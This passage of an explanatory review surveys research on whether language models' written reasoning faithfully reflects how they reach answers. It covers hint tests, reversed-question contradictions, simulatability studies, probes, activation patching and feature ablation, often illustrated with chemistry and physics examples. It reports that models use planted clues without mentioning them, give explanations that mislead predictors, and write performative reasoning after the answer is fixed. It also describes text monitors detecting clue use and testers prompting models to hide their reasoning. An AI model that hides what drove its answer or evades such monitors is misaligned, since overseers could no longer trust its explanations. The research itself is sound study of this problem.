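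METR also measured how well each model could decode each clue without written reasoning. Among 21,272 replies that used clues too hard to decode that way, METR found only three in which the model plausibly hid what it had done. This count used a relaxed standard, under which a reply passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of decoding it. A model could claim to have seen the numbers in a dream and still pass if it wrote out the arithmetic. When METR required the reply to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues.

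The relaxed standard is enough to detect that a model used a clue. OpenAI's o3, given only the problem and the model's output, detected 99.3% of the replies that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that did not. It still detected about 99% for clues that the models could decode without any written reasoning.

Without special instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers wrote an admittedly unnatural prompt that made the models use them. METR recognised that this prompt might also encourage models to mention the clues, so it recruited outside testers to write prompts that would make models hide their reasoning. Modest efforts of this kind did not change the main results.

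In science, the argument applies to a hint that a model has to calculate from a data table, but not to a remark about which option a professor prefers. It may apply to fewer hints over time, because the AI Security Institute found that newer models solve harder problems without visible reasoning, which suggests that they could decode harder hints that way too.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

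Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompt. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Exactly one answer should be yes. The 4,834 question pairs covered facts such as the locations of places, the lengths of films and people's birth dates, but none tested science.

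In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 replies, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 replies. In the reply the paper prints, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but the model did not apply the same rule to both questions.

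The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on that type of question in general, and the less accurate answer had to go in the direction of that lean. The results for some of the models were:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
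|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning trace | 0.04% |

Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean towards an answer because of how the question is phrased and then write an argument for it. Changing the word order might also lead a model to recall different facts, which would produce contradictions without any rationalisation. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, only the stated facts differed, such as a film's release date. In about 18%, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which different recall cannot explain.

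A researcher checked a sample of the final pairs and judged about 2% to be ambiguous, meaning that the same answer to both questions might not be a contradiction. Ambiguity could in principle explain every pair counted as unfaithful for the models with rates below 2%, though not GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%. But the rates would be higher if the conditions didn't exclude milder inconsistencies.

These rates are not comparable with those from hint tests, because the denominator here includes every pair, whereas in a hint test it includes only the answers that the hint switched. The researchers also chose obscure subjects with fairly close values, which gives a model more reason to guess. The nearest scientific equivalent would be for a chemist to ask which of two unfamiliar compounds has the higher boiling point, then reverse the question in a new conversation.

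Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which values of *n* the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, gave the right answer, *n* = 1. To rule out larger values, it tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which did not satisfy the equation, and then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" that appears nowhere in its working. When the researchers showed the model the same step in a separate conversation, it classified the step as invalid.

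## Using an explanation to predict the model's other answers

A hint test covers only the influence the experimenter planted. A broader test uses counterfactual questions, which are slightly changed versions of the original question, to check whether an explanation describes the model's criteria well enough for a reader to predict the model's answers. Researchers call this property simulatability because the reader uses the explanation to simulate the model.

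### When the oxygen runs short

In the potassium chlorate question, oxygen is plentiful and the answer is 0.72 g of carbon, option A. If the question supplied 2.45 g of potassium chlorate instead of 49 g, the aluminium would get only half the oxygen it needs, because 2.45 g is 0.02 mol and releases 0.03 mol of oxygen. Only 0.04 mol of aluminium would burn, forming 0.02 mol of oxide. Removing the oxygen from that oxide would take 0.03 mol of carbon, or 0.36 g, which is option B.

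If the model explained answer A by comparing the oxygen available with the oxygen needed, a reader should expect it to answer B here, and it will if it really made that comparison. But if it picked A because of a remark that a professor favoured A, and that remark is still in the prompt, it will probably pick A again, and the explanation will have misled the reader.

One changed question may not be enough to distinguish a faulty method from a correct one. The model that wrongly assumed that all the oxygen ends up in the oxide would also reach 0.36 g, because the assumption is true when oxygen runs short. Halving the original potassium chlorate to 24.5 g separates the two methods. Oxygen is still plentiful, so the right answer stays at 0.72 g, but the faulty method gives 3.6 g and leads the model to choose 0.36 g because the digits match. Since the model's explanation included the faulty method,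 a reader could predict this mistake.

A chemist could also predict B without the explanation, by solving the changed question and assuming the model will solve it too. Experimenters therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 changed questions

In the study that Mayne and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, a reference model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, receives the question, the answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the reference model's answer to the changed version, once without the explanation and once with it. The team tested 18 reference models and averaged the results over five predictors.

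The 7,000 pairs of questions included 1,000 from each of seven datasets, and every question had two possible answers. Three datasets concern whether a patient has heart disease, has diabetes or will have a recurrence of breast cancer. Three more concern whether an employee will leave, whether a person earns over $50,000 and whether a bank's customer will open a term deposit. The last consists of moral dilemmas for a self-driving car.

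Except in the dilemmas, the changed version was another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Earlier researchers often had a language model write the changed questions, and these could differ too much from the original. In one case, a model explained that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the predictor had to guess how the model would compare a pea with a dollar bill. The explanation helps only if the predictor also knows what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

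Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit of explanations by normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The predictor was wrong 30% of the time and is now wrong 20% of the time, so a third of its errors have gone. A negative score means that the predictor did worse with the explanations. The results for some of the models were:

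| Reference model | Predictors' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
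| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Every model's explanations helped predict its other answers on average, with scores from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Size mattered mostly among the smallest models. The Qwen scores rose at every step from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but Gemma 3 4B did slightly better than the two larger Gemma models, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made no clear difference.

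Explanations helped the better predictors less. The three open-weight predictors started at 65% to 68% accuracy and gained 11 or 12 points with explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash started at 78% and 79% and gained only about 5 points, which also gives them lower NSG scores. A capable reader may therefore learn less from these explanations than the averages suggest.

The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations of high-confidence answers improved predictions by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for explanations of low-confidence answers. But the high-confidence answers were right 57% of the time, no more often than the others.

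### Explanations that misled

In one of the driving dilemmas, GPT-5.2 could either let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the women were in the car's path instead, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The predictors would have got some of these cases wrong without the explanation, so it did not necessarily cause the mistake. In the breast cancer questions, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as likely when the question was changed to alter whether the patient had received radiation therapy. In the income questions, changing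 the person's race, sex or age made little difference to how often explanations were highly misleading, so the explanations did not seem to leave out a reliance on those traits.

NSG also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means that its explanations made predictions of its choices less accurate.

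Scores can also turn negative on factual questions if the experimenter picks cases where the model's explanation is likely to omit something. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) used about 100 multiple-choice questions per model on which a hint had changed the model's answer. NSG was −8.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and −19.0% for Gemma-4-12B, though only the Gemma result is clearly below zero. Since the explanations rarely mentioned the hint, a predictor who believed them would attribute the answers to the wrong cause.

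### Information about the model or about the subject

An explanation might improve predictions without revealing anything specific to the model. The predictor could learn facts about heart disease from it, or be persuaded that the original answer was well founded.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. Without explanations, the predictors expected answers to change too often, predicting a different answer in 17–39% of the cases where the reference model kept its answer. Explanations cut this to 12–20%. With Qwen3-32B as the predictor, these false alarms fell by 18 points and overall accuracy rose by 12. If the reference models kept their answers on about two-thirds of the changed questions, the fall in false alarms would account for the entire rise in accuracy. A good explanation should help a reader see which changes to a question don't matter, but a merely reassuring one could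 also reduce false alarms.

To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The replacements were almost as useful. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the best GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma. Across the five families, the drop was 1.7 to 4.3 points, so about nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation.

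That shared part may still be faithful. If two models both rely on chest pain to diagnose heart disease, one model's explanation correctly describes the other's criteria. But the experiment can't separate the effect of shared criteria from that of general medical information or reassurance. Only the small remainder is evidence that models have information about themselves that an outside model lacks.

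In another control, the predictors for the Qwen models saw only the changed question. Adding the original answer and explanation improved predictions most for the smallest Qwen model. That model gave nearly the same answer to every question, so predictors could learn most of what they needed from its answers.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may be able to inspect their own reasoning or may have learned about their own habits during training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign that models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour, using a different test based on unexpected behaviour from real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The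 researchers also trained two small models to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. A model trained on data about itself did no better than the other model trained on the same data.

Reading comprehension is a clearer case of explanations containing information about the subject matter. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) paired questions about the same Wikipedia passage. Chains of thought from Llama-3-8B raised the rate of exact predictions by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for two other models' answers. Post-hoc explanations from the three models added only 3 to 4 points. In one successful prediction, the chain of thought includes the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question asks when that office was founded. The predictor hardly needs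 to understand the model, because the chain of thought already contains the information needed to answer the follow-up question.

Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking for Qwen 3. Its reasoning traces were less helpful for predicting its other answers than the explanations it wrote for the user. The traces were over five times as long, so the relevant criteria may have been harder to find. With the changed patient records used in the study, the trace was also less likely to contain the answer to the next question.

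### Predictors that solve the question themselves

A predictor can also ignore the explanation and answer the question itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of smaller text classifiers on tasks such as judging film reviews or identifying a person's occupation from a biography. Half of the test items were ones the classifier got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Predictors that saw only the task and the possible labels scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its behaviour. Explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

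Hiding the names of the labels did not solve the problem. An explanation that revealed which label was which then performed best, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control and testing more of the items that the model gets wrong.

Science exams are especially vulnerable to this shortcut. Suppose that a model and a predictor each get 95% of a chemistry test right. If the predictor gives its own answers as its predictions, it will match the model on at least 90% of the questions without reading any explanation. With the same scores on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, explanations could improve the predictions on fewer than 20.

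The health, business and ethics questions avoid this problem because, where a correct answer existed, the reference models picked it from two options only about 58% of the time. Deciding from a short profile whether someone has diabetes means weighing several clues, and models weigh them differently. The closest scientific equivalent is probably a judgement such as which of two reaction conditions will give the better yield. A gas law calculation has fixed steps, so the results for patient records are weak evidence about explanations of physics problems. A better test for science would change questions so that sound and faulty methods give different answers, as with the halved potassium chlorate.

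### Asking the model to test itself

In another group of tests, the model generates a checkable statement about its own behaviour and the experimenter tests it in a new conversation, which requires no predictor.

For the gas cylinder question, a model might list the starting pressure and the two temperatures as essential details. The experimenter blanks them out and asks again, allowing "unknown" as an answer. If the model still answers 3 atmospheres, it did not need those details, perhaps because it had memorised the question.

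Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ran this test on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. They also had the models themselves blank out the important words, or edit the text so that their answer would change. None of the four tasks tested science. One was to judge film reviews, two were to answer questions about short passages, and one was to decide whether one statement follows from another.

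No method worked for every model and task. The largest Llama 2 model could reliably edit a film review to reverse its own verdict on it, but its lists of important words passed the test only on one set of passages and on the task about statements. On film reviews, Mistral was best at listing the important words, and Falcon 40B was best at blanking them out. These models are now old, but because the results depended on the task, a method that works for film reviews may not work for chemistry.

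Madsen and colleagues note that a failure is less informative than a success, since a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. A success can also be uninformative, because a model that blanked out the whole passage would pass, although they did not see this happen.

Later work concentrated on edits meant to change the answer, known as counterfactual self-explanations. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) found that these edits did not always change the model's answer, but that generating several and keeping one that worked solved the problem. An edit chosen this way is accurate evidence of how the model behaves, but because it was found by trial and error, it doesn't show that the model could predict what would change its answer.

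*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling of model size added about 12 percentage points to the share of edits that changed the model's answer. Going from 1 to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which would add more than 70 points, so the trend must level off as the share approaches 100%.

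Larger models may simply be better at editing text. Replacing "a moving film" with "a tedious film" would change almost any reader's verdict, so a model can succeed without any special knowledge of itself. The same doubt would apply in chemistry. Suppose a model is asked for the smallest cut in potassium chlorate that would change the mass of carbon it calculates. It should reduce the amount to just under 4.9 g, where oxygen first runs short. It could find that figure by doing the chemistry, whatever method it had used for the original answer.

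Kalyvas and colleagues found that telling the models to identify the key evidence before editing made their explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the words that people had marked as important, but they changed the models' answers less often. This result is hard to explain by editing skill alone.

### Objections to testing explanations this way

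Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models. A model's answers vary between runs and with trivial changes in wording, such as a missing comma, so an answer that changes after a question is edited may have changed for an unrelated reason. A model may also ignore the text it receives and answer from what it learned in training, or refuse to answer because the altered text is unusual.

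Mayne and colleagues measured random variation in two models' answers by repeating the same questions. A predictor who always knew each model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but the actual scores were about 35%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%, and it explains more for Qwen than for Gemma. Qwen3-32B's score also did not differ significantly across three versions of the prompt, tested on three of the datasets, though individual answers can change while the average stays the same. For a single question, an experimenter can first measure how often harmless rewording changes the answer, then count only changes beyond that rate.

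The objection about strange inputs is more serious for tests that blank out words than for those that use real patient records. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves point out that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation. If a model gives the same answer without the words it cited as its reason, the explanation was probably wrong, even if the model was relying on memory. They mention simulatability only in a footnote, as a concept rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so their criticism does not directly address it.

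Herrewijnen and colleagues would put more weight on whether explanations help people make good decisions, while accepting that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Tests of prediction could serve that aim if the predictors were people, but most studies use models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) is an exception. It used human participants as well as models, and seven changed versions of each of 50 questions. People may also be poor judges of which explanations will help them. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped them predict the model's answers.

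## Reading the model's internal activity while it reasons

Researchers cannot tell by editing a chain of thought whether a model worked out the gas cylinder's pressure ratio before writing anything or remembered the answer. To find out, they have to look at the model's internal activity, or activations, which are the numbers it computes to produce each token.

### Activations, probes and swaps

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates using the lists for earlier tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, the list has 2,560 numbers and passes through 32 layers, so a 1,000-token chain of thought produces about 82 million numbers. Anything recognisable, such as a temperature, is usually represented by a combination of these numbers and rarely by a single one.

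A probe is a small classifier that learns to find such a combination. To train one on a multiple-choice test, a researcher has the model answer thousands of questions, saves the activations and labels them with the option the model finally chose, right or wrong. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the list *h* at one token and gives each option a score, which for option A is

score(A) = w_A · h + b_A

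Here w_A is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and b_A is a constant. Training adjusts them until the option the model chose usually gets the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions. If the probe correctly predicts option A while the model is still writing its first sentence about the cylinder, the activations already contained information about the model's eventual answer.

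This is only a correlation, because the model may never use that information. To test for cause, researchers use activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Suppose one prompt heats the cylinder from 300 to 450 kelvin, which gives 3 atmospheres, and another heats it to 600 kelvin, which gives 4. The researcher copies some activations from the 600-kelvin run into the 450-kelvin run. If the model then answers 4 atmospheres, the copied activations contained the temperature and the model used them. If it still answers 3, it may have not used them or may have found the temperature elsewhere in its activations.

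### How Claude added two numbers

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers Austin. The researchers found activity representing Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which suggests the model was not simply recalling a memorised answer. The gas cylinder question would need the same kind of test, in which researchers replace activity representing the ratio of 1.5 and check whether the answer changes to match.

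The researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. It ran two calculations in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other finding its last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the nineties, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write the 5 and carry the 1.

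This explanation is valid but unfaithful, because the tracing found that the model used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally. A post-hoc explanation of a physics calculation could be unfaithful for the same reason. If the model wrote out the carrying before it answered, the explanation might be more faithful, since the answer could then depend on the written digits.

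The model's written reasoning was sometimes faithful. When it had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, its activations represented the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. On a harder problem, it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. This is weaker evidence than a positive finding would be, because the method captures only a fraction of the computation. In 2025, understanding the model's computation on a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours of work, so the method was impractical for the long traces of reasoning models.

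### Answers readable from the start

Applying a trained probe to a whole trace takes little compute. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. A linear probe predicted R1's final answer correctly only 32% of the time, little better than chance (28%), probably because few individual tokens carry the answer. They therefore used an attention probe, which learns which tokens are most informative and combines their activations. Averaged over all points in the trace, it predicted the final answer correctly 88% of the time on new questions.

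Boppana and colleagues also trained a probe on random labels, which scored 28%. They take this as a sign that the real probe reads the model's answer rather than computing it. But random labels contain nothing to learn, so that probe would have failed even if the real probe were computing the answer. Cutting the trace short and forcing the model to answer, as in the early answering test, gives better support because it requires no probe. This method also recovered the final answer early on MMLU-Redux.

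For comparison, a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) read the text up to the same point and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or none. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor matched its accuracy later. On GPQA Diamond, both started out less accurate and improved more gradually.

The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the two accuracies rose. If the probe's accuracy rose steadily from 80% to 100% over a trace while the monitor's rose from 30% to 100%, the slopes would be 0.2 and 0.7, and the score would be their difference, 0.5. A score of 0 means both improved at the same rate.

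| Model | Question set | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model's answer is already fixed but it keeps writing as though it were still deciding. In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate hardly changed.

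R1's scores suggest that its reasoning was often performative on easy questions but almost never on graduate-level science. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on GPQA Diamond was still more than half its score on MMLU-Redux.

Even R1's contrast is probably less complete than it looks. The score compares only rates of improvement, so it would not detect a constant lead. At the start of R1's GPQA traces, at least one of the probe and the forced answer already matched the final answer about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent guesses. Stopping R1 once the probe reached 80% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond and halved the number of tokens, though the abstract gives a 30% reduction. On MMLU-Redux, some of the monitor's lag comes from its instructions to name no option unless the text clearly favoured one.

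The researchers say the contrast arises because MMLU questions mainly require recall, while GPQA questions require several steps of reasoning. But they don't separate MMLU's physics calculations from its history questions, and GPQA is also harder. Smaller models trained to imitate R1 provide some evidence that difficulty matters. On the same MMLU questions, the smallest model's final answer was close to unreadable at the start of the trace and became clear only in the second half.

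### Readable but not yet settled

A model may still change its answer after a probe can read it. One MMLU-Redux question is about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 worked through the choices. At step 38, R1's reasoning turned to how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Even a well-calibrated probe is wrong about one time in ten when its confidence is 90%.

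In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a reasoning trace where the answer stops changing. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on GPQA Diamond, two mathematics sets and a set of logic puzzles. After each sentence of the trace, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it, *pᵢ*. The commitment boundary is the sentence *i* with the largest rise, *pᵢ* − *pᵢ₋₁*. If confidence starts at 0.30 and is 0.32, 0.35, 0.93 and 0.95 after the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence.

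The change was usually abrupt. On one of the mathematics sets, GPT-OSS-20B's largest rise was typically 4.6 times its second largest. Gemma reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the question set, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than task difficulty, which seems to conflict with the results for R1. Their choice of questions may explain the difference. They left out every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which excluded the easy recall questions that made R1's reasoning look performative. Their GPQA figures likewise apply only to questions where reasoning helped.

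Before the boundary, models often held a different answer with some confidence. This happened in 65% of GPQA traces from GPT-OSS-20B (409 of 626), compared with 41% on the mathematics set. Using a probe or forcing an answer then could have picked up a guess that the model later dropped. The share would probably be lower for GPQA as a whole, because all of these traces came from questions that the model got wrong without reasoning.

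To test whether text after the boundary still mattered, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems by up to 5. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its answer 61% of the time if the changes came before the boundary and 95% if they came after. With half of them changed, it kept its answer 27% of the time if the changes came before and 72% if they came after.

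Changing half the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the researchers go too far in calling the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. The test also favours their conclusion. When they changed late numbers, the model could still read the whole original derivation, but when they changed early numbers, they deleted everything after the boundary.

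A reader can't easily tell from the wording whether the answer is still open. In the same study, words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it. Boppana and colleagues found that moments when R1 changed direction on MMLU-Redux made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5% in the others. They write in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" when the probe shows large shifts, but these figures show only that the moments were about half as common without such shifts.

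### Steps that look important and steps that are

If one sentence often settles the answer, a careful reader might hope to pick it out. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on mathematics problems without reading any activations. They had small Qwen3 models continue 50 times from each point in a solution and counted how often the original answer came back. The advantage of a step is

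advantage = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before it)

One geometry solution contains two sentences that look equally important to a reader. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability did not change. In the second, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It then found a wrong sign there, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

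The readers in this study were other language models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, that had to predict each step's advantage from the text alone. Only about 2% of steps in the smallest Qwen model's solutions clearly changed the probability by more than 10 points. Without special training, the best reader scored one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

Training the readers helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, 55% to 60% of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest were consequential, close to the limit set by noise. In correct solutions, only 8% to 16% were, against a limit of 72%. Du and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions may be easier partly because the step that states the final answer is often the consequential one.

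A step with no advantage can still be essential. If a model always converts the cylinder's temperatures to kelvin, that step has an advantage of zero because every continuation from before it would also include the conversion, but the answer still depends on it. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logical expression. A reader can't predict a step's advantage from one solution, because that requires knowing how the model would usually have continued.

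This also weakens one of their conclusions. When they turned on the smallest model's reasoning mode, the share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. But each continuation from the first step contained a full new chain of thought, so the model may have needed that chain to solve the problem each time. A probe would be a better test of whether the model had the solution before it began to write.

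### Removing and moving features

Researchers can also break activations into parts that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the list of numbers into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original list from it. Because few entries are active at once, many match something recognisable, such as Chinese names spelled in the Latin alphabet. Experimenters can remove these entries, called features, or move them between runs.

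Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran five models of up to 9 billion parameters with and without a chain of thought, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in both runs. They found the features that were active in both runs at the point of answering, removed them from the run without a chain of thought, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Averaged over layers, Qwen3-8B's probability fell by 0.92 on the school science set ARC-Easy and by 0.17 on school mathematics. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by 0.37 and 0.04. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect.

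Wang and colleagues interpret a larger fall as a sign of a more faithful chain of thought. The shared features clearly matter to the direct answer, but this is weak evidence about the written reasoning. Two runs on the same question with the same answer would probably share many features whatever the chain contained. A model that chose its answer immediately and then wrote an unrelated justification could therefore score highly.

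The results add to this doubt, because ARC-Easy scored much higher than mathematics even though Lanham and colleagues' model hardly relied on its chain of thought for ARC-Easy questions. Part of the difference also arises because a probability of 0.2 can't fall by more than 0.2, so larger falls are possible on questions that a model answers confidently.

The study also found that important features did not always appear in the text. When Gemma 2 9B answered a logic question about Chinese folk art, a feature linked to Chinese-to-English translation was active, but the printed extracts from its reasoning do not mention translation. The explanation would be incomplete if this feature influenced the answer. However, the researchers removed the shared features in each layer together, so the feature's individual effect is unknown.

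In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein moved features into a run instead of removing them. They tested two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Their "chain of thought" condition placed three worked examples before the problem. They took the activations from layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

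In one setting, moving two features from the run with examples to the run without them raised the log-probability of the right answer by more than 3.2 in the larger model, making it about 25 times as likely (e³·² ≈ 25). In the smaller model, the same procedure usually made the right answer less likely. Features picked at random often helped the larger model more than those that differed most between the runs. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many features. Alternatively, almost anything from the run with examples may help, perhaps by signalling the form of the answer.

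They conclude that a chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful in large enough models. The experiment doesn't support this, because they never compared a model's written reasoning with its activations. They also don't report how often the models got the problems right, and an answer that becomes 25 times as likely may still be very unlikely. We can infer almost nothing about frontier models from these results. DeepSeek-R1 has about 240 times as many parameters as the larger Pythia model, which had no training in reasoning. Two model sizes are also not enough to establish a trend.

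### The need for open weights

Reading or changing activations requires access to the model's weights, the numbers its developer sets through training. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS have public weights but Claude does not, so only Anthropic could trace how Claude adds numbers. Feature experiments also need sparse autoencoders trained for that model, usually one for each layer. Du and colleagues' method does not read activations, but it has to restart the model from the middle of its reasoning, which is impossible if the user sees only a summary of that reasoning.

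Results from open models may not apply to closed ones. GPT-OSS-20B reached its commitment boundary about three times as far into its reasoning as Gemma did, so neither model is a reliable basis for predicting when Claude or Gemini settles on an answer to a chemistry question.

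## Prompting and training for more faithful explanations

The experiments so far mostly tested the explanations models write by default. Researchers have also tried to make explanations more faithful, either by changing the prompt or by training the model further. Any user can change a prompt, even with a closed model, but the new prompt may also change the answer.

### Sub-questions in separate conversations

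*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three reasoning methods, using an Anthropic model from the Claude 1.3 period. The first was ordinary chain of thought. In the second, the model broke the question into sub-questions and answered them one after another in the same text. In the third, the model also broke the question into sub-questions, but software sent each one to the model in a new conversation, without the original question or its answer options. The model then received the original question with the sub-questions and their answers, and chose an option.

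Suppose the gas cylinder prompt includes a remark that a professor favours 13 atmospheres. In an ordinary chain of thought, the remark is in the model's input at every step, and the model can reach 13 atmospheres by leaving the temperatures in Celsius. In a separate conversation, the input is only "What is 177 °C in kelvin?", without the remark or the answer options. Once the list contains 300 and 450 kelvin, 13 atmospheres is hard to justify. The remark can still affect which sub-questions the model generates and which option it finally picks, because both stages use the full prompt.

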